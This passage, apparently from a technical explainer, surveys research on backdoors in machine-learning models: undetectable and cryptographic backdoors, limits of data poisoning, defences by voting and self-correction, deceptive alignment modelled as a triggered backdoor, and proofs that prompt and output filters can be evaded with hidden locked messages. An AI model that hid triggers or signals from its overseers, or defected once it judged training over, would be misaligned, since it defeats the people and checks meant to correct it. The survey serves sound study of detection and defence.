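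But an inspector with the weights could still see the part of the network that checks signatures, according to *Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026), notes on a lecture by Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the theorem's discoverers. The inspector would then know that the model had a backdoor, even without being able to trigger it, and a bank would need to know only that to decide against accepting the model.

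### When the inspector has the weights

Hiding a backdoor from somebody who can read every weight is harder than hiding it from somebody who can only run the model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it is possible, but their proof covers only two simple kinds of network. Both have a single layer of units between input and output. The weights leading into that layer are random and stay fixed, so training adjusts only how the network combines the units' outputs. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers.

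In one kind of network, known as random Fourier features, each unit computes a cosine. The theorem for these networks assumes that no efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer, solves certain problems on every lattice. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problems are, roughly, to find how short the steps between its points can be. The assumption is about the worst case, but the conclusion covers typical models, because an inspector who could spot typical backdoored networks could also solve these problems on the hardest lattices. The theorem is therefore stronger than one that assumes the problems are hard on average, though the worst-case assumption could still be false.

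In the other kind of network, each unit outputs zero if its total is negative and otherwise outputs the total. The undetectability result relies on the planted clique conjecture, through the hardness of sparse principal component analysis. The paper calls this backdoor white-box undetectable too, but the conjecture still allows tests with a small advantage, such as counting a graph's edges. The result therefore supports the claim that no efficient inspector can detect the backdoor reliably, but it doesn't show that every efficient inspector's advantage is negligible.

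Neither white-box backdoor has the protection against copying that signatures provide. Anyone who sees a single input before and after the trainer's change can set off the backdoor on other inputs. A fraudulent applicant who kept both versions of the form could therefore put the firm out of business by altering forms for other applicants, or give the bank the evidence it needs to investigate.

### Certifying robustness

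Undetectable backdoors also make it hard to verify that a classifier resists small changes to its input. Even if a training algorithm produced only classifiers with no adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer with an undetectable backdoor for that algorithm could produce classifiers that have an adversarial example near every input. No efficient test could distinguish these from the robust ones.

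One such test is an efficient certifier, a program that examines a finished classifier and decides whether to certify it as robust. If it certifies 90% of the robust classifiers, it must also certify about 90% of the backdoored ones. A certifier that never certifies a backdoored classifier must reject almost all the robust ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues say that this reasoning applies to any robust training algorithm anyone may develop. This is true for certifiers that only query the model, because the black-box theorem covers every algorithm. For a certifier that reads the weights, someone would first have to find a white-box undetectable backdoor for that algorithm.

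Even for the cosine networks, the argument is weaker than it seemed in 2022. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that people without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. An efficient attack that worked only on tampered networks would reveal the tampering, so this one must also work on honestly trained networks. Neither kind of network is therefore robust, and a certifier would be right to reject both. The theorem still shows that a trainer can hide tampering, but here the tampering gives the trainer no power that others lack.

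### What unlimited computing would reveal

The barrier to finding a backdoor in the cosine networks is computational. If the network has enough units, tampering leaves a pattern in the weights that ordinary random sampling would almost never produce. An inspector with unlimited computing power could check for tampering by trying every possible key, or by comparing the model with every model that training without tampering might have produced, and would rarely be wrong.

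A black-box tester also faces a statistical barrier, because any feasible number of queries will almost certainly miss every trigger. Finding one would take something like 2^256 queries. In the signature construction, however, a tester who could inspect the weights would easily see the tampering.

It would be convenient if white-box access always turned the search for a backdoor into a question of computing, but Bogdanov and colleagues show that it does not. They study deep networks whose first layer compresses n input numbers into m by means of random weights that training never changes. They prove that a trainer can tamper with such a network so that the honest and tampered versions, with all their weights, have a total variation distance of at most about

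√(m/n),

up to logarithmic and constant factors. With a million inputs compressed to a thousand numbers, this is about 0.03. Even an inspector with unlimited computing would then have error rates adding up to about 0.97 or more. This part of the result needs no hardness assumption.

Here, the key instead lets the trainer take any input and make another, far from the first, that the network treats as almost identical. In a security system, this might let one thing pass for another. If lattice problems are hard, nobody without the key can efficiently find any such pair.

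Honest networks of this type contain such pairs too. The first layer maps a vast number of possible inputs to a few numbers, so some different inputs produce almost the same result, but an honest trainer doesn't know which. An inspector with unlimited computing power could find the pairs by exhaustive search, but their existence would not show that anyone had tampered with the network. The barrier to determining whether the trainer cheated is therefore statistical, while the barrier to finding the dangerous inputs is only computational. A buyer who cares about safety mostly needs to know the dangerous inputs, though it also matters whether a hostile party already knows them.

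| Backdoor | What the inspector sees | Models covered | Assumption | What unlimited computing would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Answers only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | Nothing, unless queries are also unlimited |
| Hidden pattern in cosine networks (Goldwasser and colleagues) | All the weights | One layer of units, with fixed random weights leading in | Lattice problems are hard in the worst case | The tampering |
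| Hidden pattern in networks with a zero cut-off (Goldwasser and colleagues) | All the weights | One layer of units, with fixed random weights leading in | Planted clique conjecture | The tampering |
| Confusable inputs (Bogdanov and colleagues) | All the weights | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and some limits on the later ones | Lattice problems are hard, needed only to keep the inputs hidden | The inputs, but hardly anything about tampering |

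Control over the random numbers used in training would help the buyer more than a faster computer. Since the white-box trainers tamper only with the randomness, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer used them as agreed. Producing the proof would take considerably more computing than the training itself. The buyer would also need to know which algorithm to ask for, and a bank that hires a firm for its expertise probably does not. The buyer can also try to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it.

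### How far the theorems reach

The theorems show that undetectable backdoors exist, but not how common they are, and they give no reason to think that ordinary training produces one by accident. In each case a person designs the backdoor and holds a key that makes it useful. If a model learns by itself to behave badly under some condition, such as after a certain date, that condition need not be hard to find. Finding it may still be difficult, but these theorems are not evidence that it is infeasible.

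The 2022 white-box proofs also apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, as Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues note in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026). The proofs use that distribution to define a clean model and compare tampered weights with it, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights in a large pre-trained model. Training also changes every layer of a modern network, which might erase a pattern hidden in the initial random numbers. Quanta Magazine described this in 2023 as the big open question. Later work, including *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), extends white-box concealment to larger hidden computations and more modern networks.

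An attack may well succeed without a proof that the backdoor is undetectable. A backdoor that defeats every known detection method is a serious problem for a buyer, even if nobody can show that it will defeat the next one. But without a proof, the barrier might disappear as soon as somebody finds a better method, as has happened repeatedly with earlier backdoors.

### Backdoors planted through training data

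All these trainers control the model or its randomness. Many attackers can only insert examples into the training data, an attack called poisoning. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that this difference in control matters a great deal.

Suppose an attacker has a secret condition and labels 10,000 texts according to whether they meet it. The attacker then trains a model to give a certain response to texts that meet the condition and to behave normally otherwise. If the model does this correctly on 95% of new texts, the training procedure has turned the labelled texts into a program that recognises the condition with that accuracy, so it is a learning algorithm for the condition. A defender with 10,000 labelled texts from the same distribution can run the same procedure and expect a program that is about as accurate.

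If an efficient algorithm can learn the condition from examples, the defender can reconstruct the condition with no more examples than the attacker used. If no efficient algorithm can learn it, the attacker cannot install it through labels, because successful training would itself be an efficient algorithm for learning it. The argument requires the model to give the attacker's response to triggers and not to other inputs. A model that always gave that response would never miss a trigger, but it would not have learned the condition.

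A secret key does not change the result. If the attacker puts the key in the prompt, a defender who sees the prompt can read the key. Otherwise, the key can affect the weights only through the labels, and the same argument applies.

This argument gives the defender an efficient algorithm, because the attacker must have used one. A bound based on the VC dimension cannot provide that. The dichotomy therefore needs no hardness assumption, although one is needed to show that some conditions are too hard to learn.

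Kaneko defines poisoning more narrowly than usual. The secret condition may influence only the labels, and the training texts must come from the same distribution as the texts on which the backdoor has to work. Real attackers can often choose the texts too, and their choice could carry information about the condition that the labels alone would not. The theorem does not cover such attacks. Kaneko says that no known poisoning attack has chosen texts this way to make a backdoor cryptographically hard to rebuild, which is reassuring but does not prove that it can't be done.

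### Attackers and defenders with equal data

Kaneko tested the dichotomy on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker fine-tuned a model to print a fixed hostile sentence in response to triggers. The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model to answer yes or no when asked whether an input was a trigger. The attacker and defender had the same number of labelled examples.

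In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy condition, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard condition, the attacker multiplied the 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The list was a trigger if this remainder was at least 512. Guessing would be right half the time in both cases. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models on new inputs.

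| Triggers in the training data | Easy condition, attacker | Easy condition, defender | Hard condition, attacker | Hard condition, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% | 49–51% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% | 48–51% | 49–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% | 49–52% | 50–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

On the easy condition, the defender did about as well as the attacker, although it knew no more about the secret position than about the secret weights. On the hard condition, neither did better than guessing. With 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models gave the right response to between 82% and 87% of their training examples, so they had memorised many of the labels without learning the rule.

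Rules of the hard type are a standard basis for cryptography, but only with far more than 16 numbers. As Kaneko acknowledges, the relevant difficulty at this size is how hard the rules are to learn by ordinary gradient-based training. A specialised algorithm might well recover the weights. The experiment therefore supports the claim that attacker and defender succeed or fail together when both fine-tune a language model, but it does not test real cryptography.

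Kaneko also tried three published attacks designed to evade particular detectors. Their triggers are a grammatical pattern, a writing style and a statistical pattern in word choice. With 10,000 triggers, the attackers' average accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, respectively, and the defenders' was 84%, 80% and 88%. Once the defender had suitable examples, disguising the triggers in these ways gave the attacker almost no advantage.

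### Where the labelled triggers come from

The defender's main weakness is relying on those examples. Kaneko assumes the defender has a representative, correctly labelled sample of triggers and other inputs. A company might collect triggers by attacking its own model or by studying an incident. If triggers are extremely rare in ordinary traffic, its logs may contain none.

Another experiment measured what it takes to get labels without being told the condition. An input was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings, with k between 1 and 10. Kaneko tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, in roughly threefold steps, and recorded how many examples the attacker and defender each needed to reduce their error rate to 5%. When the defender had correct labels, their typical requirements were the same or one step apart.

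Kaneko then gave the defender only the backdoored model. Piccolo, an existing method, searched it for strings likely to form part of a trigger, and the defender labelled inputs by running the model and checking whether it printed the hostile sentence. For one or two strings, this worked as well as correct labels. For three to eight, the defender needed about one step more data. With ten strings, most runs did not reach the target even with 10,000 examples. White-box access was therefore enough to obtain useful labels for fairly simple conditions, but less adequate for more complicated ones. The search also relied on knowing which response to look for, and a buyer with no reports of misbehaviour might not know that.

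Kaneko states that the results cover only rebuilding the condition, not detecting that a model has a backdoor, finding a single trigger or removing the behaviour. A defender who already has correctly labelled triggers knows that the model has a backdoor, and can use the rebuilt condition to recognise more triggers. The bank in the original example has just received its loan model and has no triggers. If the firm planted the backdoor through labels alone, no cryptography prevents the bank from learning the condition, but the bank first has to find some applications that meet it.

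## Defending against backdoors without detecting them

A bank that can't tell whether its loan model has a backdoor could still use the model safely if it caught each trigger as it arrived, or if it corrected the model's answers so that triggers had no effect. Either way, the bank has a specific loan application to examine, unlike an inspector who checks the model on delivery. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analyse the first approach in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. They show that for one type of backdoor, a defender with unlimited computing power almost always succeeds, while a computationally efficient defender does barely better than chance.

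### A game with a random trigger

Christiano and colleagues describe the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. Every function in the game gives a yes-or-no answer and belongs to a known class, such as all neural networks with a given architecture.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from the class.
2. The trigger is a random draw from that distribution.
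3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a backdoored function from the class. It must differ from the original on the trigger, and on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description, can run it on as many random inputs as it likes, and must say which case this is.

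Random guessing wins half the time. The class is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy.

The defence depends on the trigger being random. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, and each function in the class accepts exactly one of them. The attacker picks the function that accepts input 17, and the trigger is then drawn at random and turns out to be input 402,551. To change the output on the trigger, the attacker has to switch to the function that accepts 402,551. The defender can therefore flag any input that is accepted, and will almost never be wrong.

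An attacker who knew from the start that the trigger was 402,551 could present the function that accepts it as the original. The backdoored version would accept some other random input and reject the trigger, as it rejects nearly every input, so the defender could only guess. This backdoor makes the function's output on the trigger ordinary instead of unusual, and nothing in the two functions shows which is the original.

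### Defence by voting

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on the VC dimension d of the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or one half where these formulas give less. Defence therefore works well when ε is much smaller than 1/d and fails when ε reaches about 1/d.

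The winning strategy is to predict what the original function would have output. Suppose d is 100 and the attacker may change one output in a million. The defender runs the suspect function on 200,000 random inputs, trains a new classifier on the outputs, and uses it to predict the output for the input being checked. The batch has at most a 20% chance of including a changed output. If it includes none, the new classifier has learned only from the original function's outputs, and it is wrong on at most about one random input in 2,000. The defender repeats this with many fresh batches, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the result differs from the suspect function's output. This strategy wins at least 99.85% of the time.

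A larger batch makes each prediction more accurate but is also more likely to contain a changed answer. The defender needs a batch much larger than d but smaller than 1/ε, and no such batch exists once ε approaches 1/d. The strategy also depends on the trigger being random, because a classifier that is right on 1,999 of 2,000 random inputs could still be wrong on one an attacker picked.

A two-world argument shows that no other strategy can overcome this limit. The attacker uses d inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and chooses the original labels at random. Flipping one label produces another random labelling, so the defender cannot distinguish a backdoored function and its trigger from an original function and a random input. This statistical barrier does not depend on any unproved assumption. Running the function on more inputs does not help, since the defender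 already has its full description. A trusted answer for the suspect input would show whether it is a trigger, but a bank that could easily get such answers would have little need for the model.

The limit is severe for large models. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post by the Alignment Research Center about the paper, says that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights. For a network with a trillion weights, d would then be about 10^12, and even an unlimited defender could do no better than chance against an attacker who may change one answer in 10^12. Confidence of 95% is impossible unless ε is below about one in 10^13, and the voting strategy guarantees it only below about one in 3 × 10^14. At a billion requests a day, that rate would mean one changed answer in about 800 years. A long secret password could trigger a backdoor this rarely, but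 a topic or a writing style would come up too often.

These figures assume the least favourable distribution. ARC notes that the voting strategy would do better wherever networks need fewer examples than the VC bound, because it relies on learning. But an efficient version of the strategy in the paper uses about 600 votes for 95% confidence, and each vote requires training a new model. A second strategy draws a single function at random from those close to the suspect one, with closer functions more likely, and compares the two functions' answers. Its guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor, and a defender might be able to approximate this strategy by slightly perturbing the network's weights.

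### When the defender's computing is limited

The prediction method behind the voting theorem takes exponential time. If the class has an efficient PAC learning algorithm and ε is small enough, the defender can use that algorithm instead and defend efficiently.

A class of functions can be defendable against backdoors even if no efficient algorithm can learn it. In a class of 2^n random functions on n bits, any two functions differ on about half of the inputs. The attacker therefore cannot find a second function that nearly matches the first, and the defender wins by never flagging anything. But no efficient algorithm can learn a random function from examples. Christiano and colleagues proved this result for programs that can consult a shared source of random answers. They conjecture that it also holds for ordinary programs if one-way functions exist.

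Some classes cannot be defended efficiently because programs can be obfuscated, meaning rewritten to hide how they work without changing what they do. The relevant standard, indistinguishability obfuscation, requires that if two programs of equal size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2021 how to build such an obfuscator from well-studied hardness assumptions.

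Christiano and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions and such obfuscators exist, no efficient defender can protect the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. In the proof, the original function is an obfuscated program whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, and the backdoored function differs from it on a single input.

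The proof gets from the clean program to the backdoored one in two steps. It first replaces the calculation at the trigger with a stored copy of its answer. The program's behaviour stays the same, so obfuscation hides the replacement. The proof then flips the stored answer. A suitable pseudorandom function, which can be built from any one-way function, lets the attacker omit from the program everything that would help a reader predict the correct answer at the trigger. The flipped answer therefore looks as random as the correct one, and an efficient defender cannot notice either step.

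A defender with unlimited computing power would easily catch the same backdoor. If every program in the class takes at most 10^12 bits to write down, there are about 2^(10^12) programs. Labelling d inputs in every possible way takes 2^d functions, so the class can do this for at most about 10^12 inputs. With 256-bit inputs, the backdoor changes one answer in about 10^77, and the voting strategy fails with probability below 10^-63. The barrier is purely computational, and the secret key would remove it. As Kaneko points out, this attacker chooses the function directly, whereas someone who can only poison training labels cannot.

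*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) found a similar contrast for adversarial examples. It proves that every learning task allows at least one of a watermark based on a backdoor, a defence against adversarial examples, or a "transferable attack", which efficiently produces queries that look like ordinary data but fool every efficient defender. The paper uses cryptography to construct a task with such an attack, and also shows that tasks of bounded VC dimension allow a defence against all attackers.

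### Looking at how the answer came about

Defending small decision trees against backdoors takes less computation than learning them. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time, and each result determines which bit to test next, until the path ends in an answer. Suppose inputs are random strings of bits and the tree has at most 1,000 paths. A random input follows any given path of 17 or more tests with probability at most 2^-17, or about one in 130,000, so fewer than 1% of random inputs follow a path that long.

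A backdoor that changes very few answers needs a long path. If the original and backdoored trees each tested at most 16 bits of the trigger, they would also disagree on every other input that matched the trigger on those bits, of which there are at most 32. That would be at least one input in 2^32 (about four billion). If the attacker may change fewer than one answer in ten billion, at least one of the two paths must be longer than 16 tests. Because the trigger is random, the original tree's path is probably short and the backdoored tree's path is the long one. The defender can therefore flag any input that takes 17 or more tests and win at least 99% of the time.

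This defence uses no examples and takes about as long as running the tree once. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that learns such trees from random examples alone, though one exists for learners that can choose their own inputs.

A "mechanistic" defence uses the way a function computes its answer. For logical formulas, such a defence might flag inputs that produce rare combinations of values inside the formula. But Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every combination at every step occurs on at least one in eight random inputs, so the trigger produces no rare combination. Simplifying this formula exposes the backdoor, but it is not known whether formulas in general can be defended efficiently. Kearns and Valiant linked learning formulas to breaking RSA, but their result does not settle the question, because defence can be easier than learning.

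### Correcting the answers

The second approach does not try to identify triggers. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed averaging a model's answers over small random changes to the input, which works if the model satisfies a smoothness condition. But an attacker who wants to control the answer for one application could also change the answers for all similar ones, with hardly any effect on the model's overall accuracy.

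In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use inputs spread over the whole distribution. They compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. The underlying technique, self-correction, dates from the 1980s and was originally a way to get right answers from a program that is only usually correct.

Suppose the correct answer to an input x between 0 and 100 is the remainder when 7x is divided by 101. For x = 10, the correct answer is 70, but a backdoored model outputs 0. A defender who knows only that the rule is linear picks a random shift, say 25, and runs the model on 35 and on 25. The model outputs 43 and 74. Subtracting 74 from 43 gives −31, and adding 101 gives 70, the correct answer.

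Since the shift is random, each of the two inputs is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. If the attacker has changed 5% of the answers, at most 10% of shifts involve a changed answer, and the most common result over many shifts will almost certainly be correct. This works for every x, including any trigger the attacker chooses.

When inputs are real numbers, a shifted input might fall outside the range on which the model is accurate. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore have the defender pick two random points on a line through the input, chosen so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the allowed region. The defender runs the model on both points and extends the line through the two answers to estimate the answer at the original input, then repeats this for many pairs and takes the median estimate. The number of pairs needed does not depend on how many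 numbers each input contains, and the method needs no labelled examples.

This method reduces precision. In a region with 100 dimensions, nearly all the volume is close to the boundary, so the two points tend to be far from the input and close to each other. If they lie at distances 0.98 and 0.99, an error of 0.001 in one answer shifts the result by about 0.1. To predict a loan's losses to within £1,000 from 100 numbers, the basic theorem requires a model that is accurate to within 50p on at least 99% of applications. The true losses must also fit a linear rule that closely.

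The method extends to other kinds of function. In each case below, the inputs must be uniformly distributed.

| The correct answers are close to | What the defender gets | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function of n numbers | One corrected answer at a time | Errors grow by a factor of about n |
| A polynomial of degree k in n numbers | One corrected answer at a time, from k + 1 points on a line | Errors grow by a factor of about (nk²)^k |
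| A "Fourier-heavy" function of n bits | A complete clean model | A very accurate suspect model and some trusted examples |

For a polynomial of degree 2 in 100 variables, the growth factor is about 160,000, ignoring constants. A variant for linear functions reduces the growth somewhat and prevents the attacker from shifting the average answer, provided the noise in the correct answers is harmless.

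Any yes-or-no function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether the number of 1s in some group of bits is odd or even. In a Fourier-heavy function, every parity with a nonzero weight has a substantial one. A sufficiently accurate model must have noticeable weight on the same parities, whatever backdoor it contains. The defender can therefore query the model to find these parities, then estimate their weights from trusted examples.

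For decision trees up to log₂ n tests deep, this takes polynomial time. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all such trees from random examples alone, so an untrusted model can help a defender overcome a computational barrier. But the proof requires the model to be extremely accurate. For trees of depth 10 on 1,024 bits, the model can be wrong on only about one in 38 million inputs.

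The corrected answers are guaranteed to be essentially the same whichever sufficiently accurate model the attacker supplies. This guarantee assumes nothing about the model except its accuracy, which the defender can check with random examples. It does rely on the structure of the task, as any method must to some extent, because if the answers to different inputs are unrelated, running the model on other inputs gives no information about the one in question. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also use a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman to show that black-box correction that works for every input distribution cannot in general be more efficient than retraining from trusted examples. Loan applications are not uniformly distributed, and there is no reason to expect good answers to chatbot prompts to resemble a low-degree polynomial.

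Practical methods for language models rely on assumptions about the backdoor. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender uses a backdoor it controls to interfere with the unknown one. This could work if backdoors with the same purpose, such as bypassing a model's safety training, share internal mechanisms even when their triggers look different. Other defences filter inputs as they arrive, often by checking how the model's answer changes when the input is altered. According to a survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), such filters slow the system down and sometimes flag unusual but legitimate inputs, and attackers can design triggers to evade them.

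### A model that waits for an opportunity

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later. ARC uses the term "defection trigger" for an input with clues that training is over. A reliably cooperative model corresponds to the original function, the deceptive model to the backdoored function, and a defection trigger to the backdoor's trigger. Modelling training as an attacker is a worst-case assumption, because nobody plants this backdoor.

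The analogy has some force because a deceptive model and a cooperative one would behave almost identically in training. If the number of training examples were roughly proportional to the number of weights, training would probably correct the difference between them if they disagreed on much more than one training input in d. Any deception that survived should then be rare enough on training inputs for a defender with unlimited computing power to catch. It also makes sense to look for triggers as they arrive, since a developer can monitor a model in use.

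The weakness in the analogy between backdoors and deceptive models is the assumption that the trigger is random. A deceptive model would decide when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation, and the inputs that triggered it would differ systematically from those in training. But the voting strategy predicts well only on inputs like those it was trained on. The models trained for the vote might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the original. ARC concludes that the strategy seems to exploit a flaw in the analogy. It expects similar problems with other methods that replace a strange function with a more normal one, because deception may be a simple and general strategy.

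A mechanistic defence might transfer better if it could recognise the computation a model uses to conclude that it is no longer in training. Early experiments on detecting unusual internal activity have had mixed results. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* describes tests on language models trained to behave differently depending on whether a prompt involved "Alice" or "Bob". On non-arithmetic tasks, detection worked much less well for Llama 3.1 8B than for Mistral 7B, although both had learned the behaviour. Detection depended largely on how much the model's internal activity differed between the two kinds of prompt, and a deceptive model's activity need not differ much. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai) proposes a method that assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

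The obfuscation theorem is also a warning, but a limited one, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a cryptographic obfuscator. Still, trained networks are already hard to read, and that alone might hide the relevant computation. Unlike the defender in the game, developers can watch the whole training process. Hilton (2024), in a talk also called *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, compares this to having the attacker's secret key, and suggests examining the training data and the model during training to see when a backdoor appears.

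A buyer who outsources training does not see the training process, but may be able to obtain part of this information. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) proposes repeating the training computation to look for backdoors, without assuming anything about what triggers look like. This could expose a trainer who departs from the agreed procedure, but not deception that the procedure itself produces, since an honest repetition could produce it too. For that case, ARC proposes studying a version of the game in which the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation, but nobody has yet proved that this would make efficient defence possible in general.

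## Filtering a model's prompts and outputs

A chatbot can give a harmful answer without any backdoor, because its training text covers dangerous subjects and its safety training sometimes fails. Many developers therefore place a second, smaller model between the chatbot and its users. An input filter checks each prompt and blocks those likely to produce a harmful answer. An output filter checks the answer, often together with the prompt, before the user sees it. A company can update a filter without retraining the chatbot, and a regulator could in principle require one without seeing the chatbot's weights.

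Filters run on all traffic, so they have to use little compute. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, give the example of Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion weights, far fewer than the leading chatbots. They prove that for some models no such low-compute filter can work, and conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model.

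### Prompts that a fast filter cannot read

The main theorem concerns input filters. The filter's designers may query the chatbot while training the filter but never see the chatbot's weights. The filter must accept nearly all prompts from a program that imitates innocent users, since otherwise it could block everything.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that takes little time to create but that nobody can open without running a set number of computing steps one after another, so using more computers in parallel does not open it sooner. The proof uses a design that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed in 1996. Nobody has proved that this design has no shortcut, and a large quantum computer would break it.

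Under this assumption, every chatbot has a modified version that treats almost all innocent prompts exactly as the original does. But an attacker can write innocent-looking prompts that the modified version treats as harmful requests, and a filter that runs much faster than the chatbot can hardly tell these prompts from innocent ones. The attacker does not need to share a secret with the chatbot.

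The general reason is that programs make many random choices when they write varied text, and locked messages look random. Text can therefore carry a locked message in its choice of words that the modified chatbot has time to open, and still look ordinary to the filter or any other reader without enough time.

The innocent prompts must be varied because a small set of possible prompts leaves little room for a message. If a service accepts only 1,000 standard questions, each prompt can carry only about 10 bits, and the filter can check prompts against the list.

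The theorem does not specify exactly how much faster the chatbot must be than the filter. If opening the puzzle takes t steps, the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, where ε is some unspecified number between 0 and 1. For a trillion steps, t^ε is about 63 billion if ε is 0.9, but only a million if ε is 0.5. The theorem may therefore not cover a filter with a tenth of the chatbot's computing power. Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering needs resources comparable to the chatbot's own, which is a stronger claim than they prove.

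The number of weights is also a poor guide, because the puzzle depends on the length of the longest chain of steps. A chatbot with ten times as many weights as its filter may have only a few times as many layers. But a chatbot that generates thousands of words of reasoning before answering has a far longer chain than a filter that outputs its result immediately.

Two variants defeat stronger filters. If the attacker and the modified chatbot share a secret key, every efficient filter fails, even one with more computing power than the chatbot. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. If the chatbot has a public key, anyone with that key can write such prompts, and the filter fails even though it also has the key. This version assumes that public-key encryption is possible.

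### Answers whose harm is slow to appear

In the input theorem, the modified chatbot gives its harmful answer in plain text, so an output filter that can recognise instructions for building a bomb would stop it, however well the attacker had hidden the request. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. They are concerned with harm that is hard to recognise, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of customer.

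For these cases they represent harm by a function that gives each answer a score, which stands for what eventually happens in the world. Neither the chatbot nor the filter can look up the score while in use, and calculating it may take far longer than either can run. Again assuming that the 1996 puzzle is secure, they prove that any chatbot with varied enough answers has a counterpart of similar speed whose answers are harmful by some such score. No efficient filter can tell these answers from the original chatbot's harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the chatbot. This is because a chatbot can create a puzzle much faster than any filter can solve it, and the harm score depends on what the puzzle hides.

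The proof constructs the harm score along with the chatbot, so it shows that there is some notion of harm that no efficient filter can catch. It does not show this for any familiar kind of harm. In the formal version, solving the puzzle takes exponential time, so a human reader could not do it either. A reader could solve an easier puzzle and do the harm, but the theorem would then cover only filters much faster than that reader, and would not rule out a filter that works on the answer for as long as the person misusing it. This is less reassuring for the business plan, which can do harm without anyone calculating its effects first.

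### Filters that rewrite prompts

A filter can also change a prompt before passing it to the model, for example by replacing words with synonyms, to try to destroy anything hidden in it. Ball and colleagues link the limits of this approach to watermarking, which hides a pattern in generated text that someone with the key can detect.

If a watermark is undetectable without the key and survives every edit the filter is allowed to make, an attacker can use it to send a secret signal to a modified chatbot that has the same key. The filter cannot remove the signal by rewriting the prompt. It also cannot distinguish marked prompts from innocent ones, so to block the signal it would have to reject innocent prompts as well.

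This result holds only if the watermark survives the filter's edits. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows how to make a watermark that survives all edits, so the theorem does not apply to a filter that rewrites prompts thoroughly enough. Such a filter might also remove details that an innocent user needs.

| What the filter does | What the attacker needs besides a modified chatbot | Which filters fail | Assumption |
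|---|---|---|---|
| Reads prompts | Nothing secret | Those much faster than the chatbot | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Reads prompts | A secret key shared with the chatbot | All efficient ones | One-way functions exist |
| Reads prompts | The chatbot's public key | All efficient ones | Public-key encryption is possible |
| Reads answers | A kind of harm that is very slow to judge | All efficient ones | Time-lock puzzles exist |
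| Rewrites prompts | A secret key shared with the chatbot | All efficient ones limited to certain edits | A hidden watermark survives those edits |

These barriers are computational. A filter with enough time could solve the puzzles or search for the keys, but more examples of prompts and answers would not help an efficient filter.

### Can safety come from outside the model?

All five results concern chatbots that somebody has built to misbehave. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) stress in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Greg Gluch, that the main theorem does not show that an honestly trained chatbot is open to attack. The modified chatbot contains what amounts to a planted backdoor, a routine that looks for locked messages and follows the instructions in them.

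Ball and colleagues reply that a filter imposed from outside has to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. In an earlier version of the work, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) call their models "contrived" but point out that artificial-looking flaws have caused real losses. Experts had regarded a weakness in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network as a theoretical curiosity before thieves used it to steal over $60 million in 2016.

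This is a good reply for a regulator who cannot inspect a company's model and does not trust the company. It matters less to a developer filtering its own chatbot, because the developer can inspect the weights and control the training.

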